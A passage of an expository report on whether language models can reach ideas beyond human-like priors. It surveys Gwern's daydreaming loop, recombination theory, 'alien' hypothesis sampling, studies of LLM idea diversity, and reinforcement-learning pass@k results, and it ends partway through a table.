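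However, a model can have information about two fields without connecting them. A prompt about soil bacteria makes text about soil bacteria likely, and if people writing about bacteria rarely mention auction theory, the model will rarely mention it either.

The essayist Gwern Branwen proposed a way round this in *LLM Daydreaming*, which he wrote to explain why language models had, in his view, yet to make a genuine breakthrough. (He wrote it before the 2026 AI results in mathematics.) Gwern noticed that people often have ideas while their minds wander, whereas a language model does nothing between prompts. He suggested a background loop that draws two concepts at random from a store and prompts a model to find a non-obvious connection between them. A second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Results that score well go into the store, where the loop can later pair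 them with other concepts.

In this design, a random draw chooses the pair of concepts, and the language model only has to explain how they might be related. Without the draw, a model might need a hundred million attempts before it mentioned auctions in a discussion of bacteria, but the draw gives that pair the same chance as any other. The proposals therefore become much less human-like without any change to the model, though the connection between the concepts still comes from a human-like prior.

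The background search is expensive because almost all pairs of concepts are worthless. Gwern estimated, by analogy with people, that it might cost up to about twenty times as much as ordinary use, and called this the "daydreaming tax". Few users would pay it for an occasional insight. He expected AI companies to run such searches mainly to produce training data for smaller, cheaper models. Limiting the search to closely related concepts would save money but might exclude the most valuable pairs.

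Trying every pair of the 161,000 patent codes once would take about 13 billion draws, or $130 million at a cent each. Trying every triple would cost about $7 trillion. Gwern doubts that a loop needs to draw triples. If any two of the three components form something interesting, the loop will store that result and can later combine it with the third. The loop would miss a discovery in which no two parts are interesting without the third, but he thinks such discoveries may be too rare to be worth looking for.

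A large company could afford the 13 billion draws, but it would then need to find the good ideas among them. Suppose one pair in a million is valuable, and the critic approves every valuable pair and one in a thousand of the worthless ones. It would approve about 13 million ideas, only 13,000 of them valuable. People or laboratories would have to test all the approved ideas to find the valuable ones, which brings back Weitzman's bottleneck. The feedback makes the critic's errors more serious, because a false idea it approves becomes an ingredient in later ones. Gwern himself asks whether outside review should come before anything enters the store, since the search may be "dangerously self-adversarial".

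### The problem of grain

A common objection is that the recombination theory explains nothing because it is true of everything. Every book recombines letters, and every drug recombines atoms. *Scientific Creativity* (2019), a presentation by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, states the theory in its most general form, that all creativity, discovery and invention inevitably require some combinatorial process. It is hard to imagine a discovery that would count against this claim.

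The difficulty of a search depends heavily on the size of the parts, though. Felin and Singell calculate that somebody pressing keys at random on a 50-key typewriter would type "technology" about once in 98 quadrillion attempts. Somebody drawing at random from a list of 100,000 English words would get it about once in 100,000. Only the second search is feasible. The claim that inventions are recombinations therefore becomes testable when someone lists the components before looking at the inventions and says how many an invention may combine.

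*Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) breaks anti-allergic drugs down into functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule behaves. Chemists already used these groups to design drugs, and a standard algorithm can identify them. Among new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% were new combinations of groups found in earlier drugs, and 13% contained a group that no earlier drug had. These percentages depend on what counts as a component, since none of the drugs would have a new component if Teng had counted atoms, and nearly all would if he had counted whole molecules.

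Teng's results support the claim that most novelty is recombination, at a level of detail that chemists use, but they don't show that this is true of the most valuable novelty. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, those with new groups raised the company's share price more when it patented them, and later patents cited them more. This report is about the largest advances, so the 13% could matter out of proportion to their number.

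Such a list is harder to make for theories. Felin and Singell object that technology has no equivalent of a 26-letter alphabet, because what counts as a usable component depends on the observer's purpose and theory. *Coherent and Creative Conceptual Combinations* (Thagard, 1997) gives "sound wave" and "natural selection" as examples of creative combinations of concepts. Both words in "natural selection" were familiar before Darwin, but someone who paired them at random in 1830 would still have lacked his argument that small inherited differences in survival can add up over many generations to a new species. For a search, the phrase matters less than how many attempts a model trained on everything published by 1830 would need to produce that argument.

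### Two readings of general relativity

General relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in November 1915, is a hard case for the recombination theory because it replaced Newton's force of gravity with the curvature of space and time, which seems to be a new concept. Yet most of its components were old. Einstein started in 1907 with the idea that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration, which rests on the fact, known since Galileo, that all bodies fall at the same rate. In 1912 he adopted the metric tensor, ten quantities at each point that determine distances and times. The mathematics came from nineteenth-century geometry, and his friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, helped him use it.

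Einstein then needed field equations to describe how matter determines the metric. *Einstein's Physical Strategy, Energy Conservation, Symmetries, and Stability* (Pitts, 2016) recounts how historians have shown that he found them partly by relying on familiar physics. The equations had to agree with Newton's theory when gravity was weak, conserve energy and resemble those of electromagnetism. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, argue from his writings at the time that he used the framework he had built around his unsuccessful equations of 1913 as a scaffold for the final ones. Their account contradicts Einstein's later claim that he had simply picked the most natural mathematical candidate. A reviewer in Mathematical Reviews (2023) called generalized covariance, the requirement that the laws take the same form in every coordinate system, Einstein's greatest discovery, but added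 that he did not invent it.

The argument that general relativity introduced a new concept starts from the role it gives geometry. In earlier physics, space and time were a fixed background against which things happened. In Einstein's theory, matter changes the geometry of space and time, and that geometry guides how matter moves. In 1905, physicists knew about gravity and mathematicians knew about curved geometry, but neither group had the idea that a falling body follows the straightest available path through a curved spacetime. Einstein also had to give up the assumption that coordinates directly represent readings on rulers and clocks. On this reading, describing general relativity as gravity plus curved geometry leaves out the new idea that connects them.

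Both readings fit the history, but a search would face a different difficulty under each. If general relativity was a recombination, a language model trained on everything published before 1912 would have had an advantage over Einstein, because it would have read the geometry that he needed Grossmann's help to use. A loop like Gwern's would eventually have paired that geometry with gravity by chance. If the theory needed a new concept, the model would also have had to work out why the pairing was worth taking seriously.

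Either way, the search would have needed a very good evaluator, because a good proposal can easily be rejected. In the winter of 1912–13, while working with Grossmann, Einstein wrote down the right starting point for the field equations in his notebook and then discarded it on physical grounds. *How Einstein Found His Field Equations*, by Janssen and Renn, reproduces part of the notebook with annotations. Pitts takes part of his title from Einstein's explanation: "but Grossmann & I believed that the conservation laws were not satisfied". They were mistaken, and Einstein took almost three more years to return to the idea.

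## The middle view: familiar parts in combinations people would not propose

On the middle view, a search can keep human concepts but should combine them in ways people usually don't. The standard example comes from the information scientist Donald Swanson. Some medical researchers had linked Raynaud's disorder, which restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes, to blood viscosity, and others knew that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Hardly anybody knew both literatures, so nobody had proposed fish oil as a treatment until Swanson did. Later experiments supported his proposal. The combination had low cognitive availability even though each half was familiar to somebody. If this is why people usually miss good ideas, records of who works on what should help predict which ones they will miss.

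### Predicting discoveries from who works on what

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, tested this on materials and drugs. In psychology, the "availability heuristic" is people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Sourati and Evans extend the idea to whole fields. The more scientists write and talk about a combination of topics, the more easily their colleagues think of it.

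They defined a discovery as the first published report that links a material to a property, such as a compound to ferroelectricity (a reversible electric polarization) or a drug to a disease. They then built a network that ties each paper to its authors and to the materials and properties it mentions. A program takes random walks through this network, starting at a property. It jumps to a random paper that mentions the property, picks an author or a material from that paper, jumps to another paper that shares it, and so on. If someone who studies ferroelectricity once worked with lead titanate, some walks will pass from one to the other through that person, even if no paper mentions both.

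Sourati and Evans treated each walk as a sentence, removed the authors' names, and gave the sentences to a standard algorithm that assigns similar vectors to words that occur near one another. For each property, they predicted the 50 materials whose vectors were most similar to the property's. Using only papers from before 2001, they ranked 100,000 inorganic compounds for three energy-related properties and checked the predictions against discoveries published by the end of 2018. On average, about twice as many predictions were correct as with an earlier method that learned from the text of abstracts. When they matched about 4,000 approved drugs to 100 diseases, the improvement was 43%. For COVID-19, 36 to 38% of the treatments they predicted entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for the text-based method.

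These results reflect what scientists choose to investigate more than what works. A drug counted as a successful COVID-19 prediction if a trial began, even if the drug later failed. A version that ignored authors still did much better than the text-based method, so information about authors explains only part of the improvement. That information mattered most where few papers mentioned the property. The timing of discoveries is better evidence that availability matters. For the energy-related properties, for COVID-19 and for most of the diseases, discoveries came sooner when the researchers who had worked on the material overlapped more with those who had worked on the property.

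### Steering away from the crowd

A program that can estimate which ideas are available to researchers can also avoid them. Sourati and Evans gave each material a plausibility score, based on how closely published text associates it with the property, and a remoteness score, based on how many steps separate the two in the network of authors. A weight, β, combines the scores. At β = −1 the program picks the ideas closest to people in the field, at 0 it uses only plausibility, and at 1 only remoteness.

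As β increased, fewer predictions matched later discoveries, and for most properties the matching discoveries took longer to appear. Scientists never published most of the predictions at high β, so Sourati and Evans needed another way to judge them. For about 45% of the properties, they had a score that didn't depend on whether anyone had made the discovery. For thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity, the score was a quantity calculated from quantum mechanics. For diseases, it measured how close a drug lies to the disease in a network of interacting proteins. The share of predictions that scientists later discovered fell sharply around β = 0, but the theoretical scores held up until nearly β = 0.4, rising above the average for published discoveries before they fell. Predictions were most consistently promising at β between 0.2 and 0.3.

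Sourati and Evans did not test these materials in a laboratory. Their theoretical scores rest on what scientists already accept, so they would miss a material that works for a reason nobody has thought of. The collapse at high β is also weak evidence against remote ideas themselves, because the formula gives plausibility hardly any weight there. With a more accurate plausibility score, it might be worthwhile to search further from what people would propose.

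All these ideas join one material to one property, so someone might have thought of them if the right two researchers had met. Sourati and Evans (2021) first described "alien" hypotheses in *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, where they also mentioned another class that is too complex for people to conceive or search through, such as cocktails of many drugs. The parts would still be familiar, but people could not find the combinations however science was organized.

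### Alien sampling, step by step

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, applied the same principle to research on large language models, where an idea usually has more than two parts. They collected 16,068 papers from nine conferences between 2017 and 2025. A language model summarized the methods in each paper and split the summary into short, self-contained statements. One statement, for example, is that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated features, which makes the network hard to interpret. A clustering algorithm then grouped about 82,000 statements into 273 "idea atoms", and the average paper contains 3.4 of them.

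The atoms are rather loose categories. The algorithm at first left 63% of the statements outside every cluster, and Artiles and colleagues then assigned most of these to the nearest cluster. Two papers with the same three atoms may therefore contain quite different ideas.

The next step was to train a coherence model, a small transformer that predicts a paper's next atom from the previous ones. The coherence of a set of atoms is the average log-probability the model assigns them, so it is high when the set resembles combinations found in real papers.

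Artiles and colleagues also needed an availability model. The network that Sourati and Evans used works poorly here because machine learning researchers publish on so many topics that almost any atom is within two steps of any other. One author's papers cover 145 of the 273 atoms. Artiles and colleagues instead hid a few of each author's atoms and trained a model to match the hidden atoms to the rest. To score a new combination, the model compares it with 39,791 authors and takes the median similarity of the ten closest, so that one researcher with very wide interests can't alone make an idea count as available.

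The sampler ranks each combination by

F = (1 − β)·C + β·U,

where C is its coherence and U its unavailability, both standardized so that they are on the same scale. Here β runs from 0 to 1, so its values can't be compared with those of Sourati and Evans. There are 3,353,896 ways to choose three atoms from 273, and the two models can score them all in under 15 minutes. Artiles and colleagues set β to 0.7, took the top 300, and had a language model write each one up as a research idea.

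The availability model was tested on researchers who were not in its training data, using combinations of atoms that each researcher had used separately but never together. Given the right researcher and a wrong one, it would identify the right one about two times in three. The model measures something real, but "unavailable" is a noisy label.

### How far the departure paid

In the most informative test, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the atoms and both models using only papers from before 2025, which gave 191 atoms and 1,143,135 possible triples. They then counted how many of the 10,000 highest-ranked triples matched the 2,424 combinations in papers from 2025. Of those 2,424 combinations, 1,411 were strictly novel, meaning that no earlier paper in the collection contained all three atoms.

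| β | Matches among all 2,424 | Matches among the 1,411 strictly novel | Proposals per strictly novel match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (coherence only) | 762 | 29 | 345 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 | 250 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 | 625 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| Random choice (expected) | 21.2 | 12.3 | 810 |

Coherence alone did 35.9 times better than chance, but mostly by predicting repetition. It found 733 of the 1,013 combinations that had already occurred and only 29 of the 1,411 that hadn't. Raising β to 0.4 lost 320 of the repeats and gained 11 novel combinations, which is worthwhile for anyone who wants new ideas. But the gain is small and comes from one year in one field, and β = 0.4 was one of eleven settings, so luck may explain part of it. Even the best setting missed 97% of the novel combinations.

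The 2025 ICLR machine learning conference selected *Judge Decoding*, a paper about a faster way to generate text, for a talk. The paper's combination ranked 1,489th on coherence alone and first with the availability term at β = 0.5. Both ranks are within the top 10,000, though, so it would have been found at either setting.

At β = 0.6, the list had 16 novel matches, barely more than the 12 expected from a random list. The sampler's usual setting is even higher, at 0.7. Artiles and colleagues chose it independently of this test, because a language model judged that it gave the best mix of originality and coherence.

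The decline at high β has two possible explanations. The ideas may have been poor, since coherence counts for only a tenth of the score at β = 0.9. The coherence model has also seen few examples like these, so more of the top-ranked triples may rank highly because of its errors. Or the ideas may have been good but nobody thought of them, which is what the availability model is supposed to predict. A combination counts as a match only if someone publishes it within a year, so an overlooked breakthrough and a senseless jumble both count as misses. The test supports a moderate departure from human proposals, but it can't show whether a larger one would have been worthwhile.

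### Whether the ideas were any good

Artiles and colleagues also compared their sampler's 300 ideas with 300 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 300 from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models chose their own triples from the full list of atoms. To measure diversity, the researchers estimated the number of distinct ideas in each set, giving less weight to ideas that share atoms. The estimate was 225.2 for the sampler and 56.5 for Claude when each of Claude's ideas came from a separate prompt.

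That comparison exaggerates the sampler's advantage, because a model that can't see its earlier answers has no way to avoid repeating them. When Claude chose all 300 in one session, its score rose to 197.9. Triples chosen at random scored 250.4, so diversity is easy to get if quality doesn't matter.

The evidence on quality is weak. Ten people with postgraduate degrees each rated one idea per method. The sampler and Claude both averaged 4.03, random triples 3.75, and Gemini 3.68. Ten ratings per method are too few to separate scores this close. Random triples also did surprisingly well, perhaps because Claude wrote up the ideas for every method and can make almost any three atoms sound like a sensible project.

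For larger comparisons, Artiles and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a judge. In a tournament between ideas, the sampler won 55.6% of its matches, Gemini 54.4% and Claude 48.9%. But the researchers had asked the judge to favour coherent ideas that people would be unlikely to have, which is what the sampler is designed to find. They also had an automated research system run preliminary experiments on ten ideas per method and write reports, and the judge ranked the sampler's reports highest on average. Fifty people with relevant expertise compared some of the same reports. GPT-5.5's choices matched theirs 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. The judge's choices were therefore not unusual, but the experts' agreement was not much above chance.

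Two of the authors co-founded Tiptree Advanced Systems, which funded the work and develops commercial tools for finding research ideas. Artiles did the work as an intern there. These ties are a reason to want an independent replication, and the authors have released their code for one.

They acknowledge that their method can only recombine concepts already in the literature, so it could not supply a new concept of the kind that general relativity may have needed. They also warn that the availability model cannot distinguish ideas people have overlooked from those they avoid for ethical or safety reasons. In a field whose results could be misused, searching for ideas that people are unlikely to propose might lead to the experiments that researchers have decided not to do.

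### Whether language models propose as widely as people do

The human-like prior in this debate usually belongs to a language model, which may propose a narrower range of ideas than the people it learned from. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They used an embedding model to score how similar the answers were, with scores close to 1 for texts with similar meanings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

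This shows that models repeat themselves, but people might do the same. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the study included no human answers. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that two answers to the same request typically have a similarity score of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and that 20 to 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real.

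Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared models' ideas with people's. They took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and natural science and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each one. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked each model for a new idea. Another model then classified the ideas from the papers and the models by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of method they used.

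Only 12.1% of the human ideas set out to connect separate lines of research, compared with 47.1 to 64.2% of the models' ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5 to 38.7% of the models'. Human ideas were spread more evenly over the categories. People were about ten times as likely as the models to propose replacing one component with another, and they more often separated two things that earlier work had treated as one. Letting a model reason at length before answering made this imbalance worse in both models that Chen and colleagues tried. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the share of connecting ideas rose from 49.7% to 71.1%.

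The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the human ideas had passed peer review while the models' were first attempts. Chen and colleagues had also asked the models to find gaps across several papers, which encourages connecting ideas, although they report that other prompts made little difference. Even so, the gap is large, and it counts against the view that models only need to recombine more. They already recombine far more often than people do, but in a generic way. Alien sampling might not fix this, because the topics vary but each idea is still meant to join three atoms.

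Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *IdeaTaste* that the breadth of a model's proposals depends heavily on how the model is prompted. They gave six models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and compared over 90,000 proposals with papers from 2026. Their diversity score measures how much of each idea, such as its problem or approach, is absent from all similar ideas in the same set. In research on machine learning systems, the human papers scored 85%. The model K2 Horizon scored 49% when it chose its own topics, but just under 85% when it received assigned topics and could read earlier proposals. The other five models scored between 53% and 83% with the same help.

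The broader proposals were hardly any closer to the research people went on to do. On average, the models' proposals matched the ideas in the 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. Making the set of proposals up to 17 times larger fell far short of closing the gap. The models' proposals often addressed the same problems as people's work but seldom took the same approach.

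Zhong and colleagues asked eleven reviewers to judge 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the reviewers rated expected success at 70.7 for the human papers, 54.2 for proposals that matched a human paper, and 46.6 for proposals that matched none. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions, not the missed opportunities that a supporter of the middle view might hope to find.

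This is evidence against assuming that a proposal is promising because a model makes it and people don't. It is weaker evidence against a search like alien sampling, because the unmatched proposals weren't selected for being both plausible and unavailable to people. The reviewers also predicted success without running experiments, and Silver and Sutton expect such judgements to undervalue unfamiliar strategies. The reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have influenced their scores.

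If models propose a narrower range of ideas than people do, calling their proposals "human-like" overstates their breadth. A developer can then steer a model far from its usual proposals, for example by assigning it topics, and still get ideas that some specialist would have had. An evaluator tested on the work of a whole field may judge those ideas quite well.

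## How far sampling and reinforcement learning can take a human-trained model

The three views first disagree about whether a system that starts from human data stays confined by it. Sampling whole ideas from a human-like prior becomes impractical as the ideas get less probable, because an idea with probability p takes about 1/p attempts to find. But a developer can have the model work step by step, with a check after each step, or train it on its own successes. Either method may reach ideas that no realistic number of whole-idea samples would have produced.

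### Checking steps instead of whole ideas

A proof that needs five unusual moves, each with probability 1/100, takes about 10^10 complete attempts to find. If the checker can verify each move as it is made, the search takes about 100 draws per move, or 500 in all. A sixth move would multiply the number of complete attempts by 100 but add only 100 draws to the move-by-move search. In general, finding m moves, each with probability p, takes about (1/p)^m attempts when the checker evaluates only the complete proof, and about m/p draws when it evaluates each move.

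Few checkers can do this. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but most valid steps make no progress toward a proof, so the developer also needs a guide that estimates progress, such as a learned model. Suppose the guide approves every right move but also 1% of the wrong ones. About half the moves it approves are right, and about one in 31 five-move chains is entirely right. If Lean rejects the wrong chains once they are finished, the search takes about 8,000 draws. If the guide approves 10% of wrong moves, the search takes about seven million draws, which is still less than a thousandth of the original number.

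A guide that rejects correct moves does more damage. In the winter of 1912–13, Einstein discarded the right starting point for general relativity. A guide with the same judgement would have discarded it too, and all later samples would have built on something else.

Checking each step reduces the number of samples a search needs, but it doesn't keep the results close to the prior. Taking the best of 100 options at each of five steps uses only 500 draws, yet it can move the result up to 5 × 3.62 = 18.1 nats from the prior, because the divergences of successive steps add up. Moving as far by choosing among complete attempts would take about 200 million of them. An evaluator can therefore face very unusual candidates even after a small search.

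### Searching from constraints and subgoals

People and good search algorithms usually rule out most options early, rather than generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones. An engineer designing a bridge starts from the span, the load and the budget, which rule out most designs before she has drawn any. Suppose a design involves ten choices with ten options each, for ten billion possible designs. If one constraint involves only the first two choices, and five of the 100 possible pairs satisfy it, then checking 100 pairs eliminates 95% of the designs.

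She can also relax the problem by ignoring every constraint except the tightest, solving the easier problem that remains, and then bringing the others back. Route-finding programs use a similar trick. They use the straight-line distance to the destination, which would be the length of the route if nothing were in the way, to help choose the most promising roads to explore first. They also find routes to places along the way instead of proposing whole routes. Shortcuts like these depend more on the surroundings than on the goal, so the same one can help with many problems.

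A language model that reasons at length can do some of this within a single attempt, by setting subgoals and abandoning lines of reasoning that break a constraint. It may therefore be quite likely to find an idea it can derive, even if it would be very unlikely to guess that idea outright. This weakens the argument that breakthroughs are too improbable to find.

However, the model also learned from people which constraints to take for granted. For centuries geometers assumed that the parallel postulate had to be true. A search that made the same assumption would have excluded non-Euclidean geometry, however good its reasoning. Dropping one such assumption can make proposals less human-like with fairly little change to the rest of the search, but it is hard to know which assumption to drop.

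### How reinforcement learning uses a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts. The model writes a solution, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure's is −0.38.

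If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight contains a success. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model most needs to learn from problems just beyond its ability, but these are also the most likely to give it no signal.

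Training can also suppress rare solutions that the model already had. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for how often a group of attempts provides a training signal but misses a particular rare solution. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem succeed, but only one attempt in 100 uses a certain unusual method that also works. By this formula, 92% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures but no example of the unusual method. Training on such a group tends to make the usual methods more likely and the unusual one less likely. The figure is 49% for groups of two, but half of all groups that size provide no training signal. It is under 1% for groups of 512, which few developers can afford.

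Developers can reduce this loss, because part of the narrowing comes from what they choose to reward. Plyusov and colleagues gave less weight to groups in which most attempts succeeded. With Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, this raised the share of maths problems solved within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for giving several different correct answers at once. On programming tasks, the average number of distinct programs in a set of answers rose from 2.09 to 2.98, and the number of correct ones from 0.98 to 1.35. The model's sets of answers also improved on medical diagnoses, but its first answer was right only 42% of the time, compared with 50% after ordinary training.

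### What training adds and what it removes

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RLVR lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. In mathematics, they compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B and of Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with and without RLVR training. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to the AIME, a difficult American high-school competition.

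The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Tests in programming and visual mathematics followed the same pattern.

The pass@k curves of a base model and its trained version can cross. For example, suppose the base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 then rises from 10% to 45%, but average pass@100 falls from nearly 100% to about 50%.

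Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B for longer and tested it on the MATH500 benchmark and on 821 competition problems it hadn't trained on.

| GRPO training steps | Competition problems, pass@1 | Competition problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
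| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed and even rose slightly on MATH500. Later steps improved pass@1 only a little and reduced pass@256 more.

The lists of solved problems are consistent with this. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved 19 of those.

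Yue and colleagues call the prior a "double-edged sword" because a model needs it to write correct solutions often enough to be rewarded, but it also keeps most attempts near what the base model would write. Attempts that stray further are usually nonsense, which training then discourages. Imitating a stronger model's solutions did raise the whole pass@k curve, because it brought in that model's proposals. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model past its base.

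### What "could not reach" means

No finite number of failures shows that a model cannot produce an answer. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems the model would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Nearly every problem is inside that boundary, because a language model gives every text some probability. In practice, the paper counts a problem as out of reach if all 64 attempts fail.

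If a model fails a problem 64 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence. After 256 failures the limit is about 1.2%, and after 1,024 it is 0.3%. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average would fail 64 times in a row about 73% of the time. A claim that training made a problem solvable may therefore reflect only a higher success rate, for example a rise from one in 200 to one in 20.

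A large k also makes lucky guesses more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone picking numbers at random would get about 6% of the problems right in 64 attempts, 23% in 256 and 64% in 1,024. This probably favours base models, whose answers vary more, because a trained model that keeps repeating one wrong answer gains nothing from further attempts.

Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On the school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it had answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, they first removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning, which left 18. The base model had valid reasoning for five of the six hard problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. These samples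 are small, but the programming results support the findings, since a program hardly ever passes a full set of tests by luck.

### Results that claim more than reweighting

Zhai and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a model that can search for documents. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions and tested it on questions whose second search depends on the result of the first, such as the nationality of a film's director. A model limited to one search can't find the answer that way, however many attempts it gets. With five searches allowed, the original model solved 77 of 100 such questions within 64 attempts, and the trained model solved 81. The trained model did slightly worse than the original on a single attempt, but its lead grew as the number of attempts increased.

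Results changed on only six questions, with five gained and one lost. If each change had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On maths problems, which were not in the training data, the trained model gained three and lost three, so changes of this size can arise by chance.

Their comparison with imitation is stronger. A copy of the model trained to imitate worked solutions to the same 200 questions solved only 73. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitator missed, and missed one that the imitator solved. It also tried about 45 search strategies per question in 64 attempts, compared with the imitator's 15. This supports Silver and Sutton's preference for learning from results. But Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly reweighted strategies the original model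 already had, so their "expansion" is largely a reduction in the number of attempts needed to find a solution.

Cai and colleagues report a larger effect. In each of three rounds, they gave a model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those near the limit of its ability. They chose 20 of these, had a teacher model write solutions, briefly trained the first model on them, and then ran GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

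This shows that a little outside help can get training past problems on which every attempt fails. The teacher's solutions supplied the missing steps, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can do this alone.

There are also reasons to doubt Cai and colleagues' measurements. Before training, their Qwen3-8B was given 256 attempts at each problem and solved only about 18% of them, averaged over the 2024 and 2025 AIMEs. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base solved 37% of the same problems with 16 attempts at each. Cai and colleagues' settings may therefore have kept their starting models from solving some problems they were capable of solving. Their counts of unsolved problems also don't match their percentages. For one model, they count 86 unsolved problems, but the percentages imply 53.

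In *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model without a stronger teacher. They show the model the correct answer, ask it to reason towards that answer, and train it on the reasoning that worked. After ten hours of training on university chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 82.9%, compared with 73.9% for GRPO and 41.5% before training. The method requires a known answer, so it is hard to use on open problems.

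Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, as evidence that prolonged and carefully controlled reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve more problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers partial support. Short training mostly taught a small model to format its answers, but another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when grading ignored format. In a separate test, the paper examined 29 school word problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token but its trained version got right. The base model could already solve all 29 within 64 random attempts, and a single random attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on average.

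Reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. To find out which changes mattered, Zhang and colleagues let the base model write each solution but substituted the trained model's most probable token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain on its own.

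Training had done more than make the base model's most likely solutions even more likely. Zhang and colleagues tested that effect directly with a sampler that raises the probability of each whole text to the fourth power, and found no consistent gain on the AIME. The mixture of the two models also kept much of the base model's variety. It solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

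The mixture's solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, about 250 of them borrowed. If the base model had given each borrowed token a one-in-three chance, it would have chosen all 250 about once in 10^119 attempts. A long text can therefore be extremely improbable even if no single token in it is surprising. The base model still solves some of the problems because many other texts lead to the same answer.

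### How small changes add up

A developer can train a model on its successes, collect new successes from the improved model, and train again. If training penalizes drift from a reference model, the effect of repeated rounds depends on which model is the reference. The optimal model is the reference model with its output probabilities reweighted by exp(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference is always the original model, more rounds change nothing once training has reached that optimum, but if it is the model from the previous round, each round multiplies the weights by another such factor.

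Suppose β is 1 and an idea with a starting probability of one in a million earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. With a fixed anchor, its probability can rise to at most 2.7 in a million. The table shows the result when the anchor moves and each round reaches its optimum.

| Round | Probability of the idea | Divergence from the previous model (nats) | Divergence from the original model (nats) |
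|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00015 | 0.00005 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.19 |
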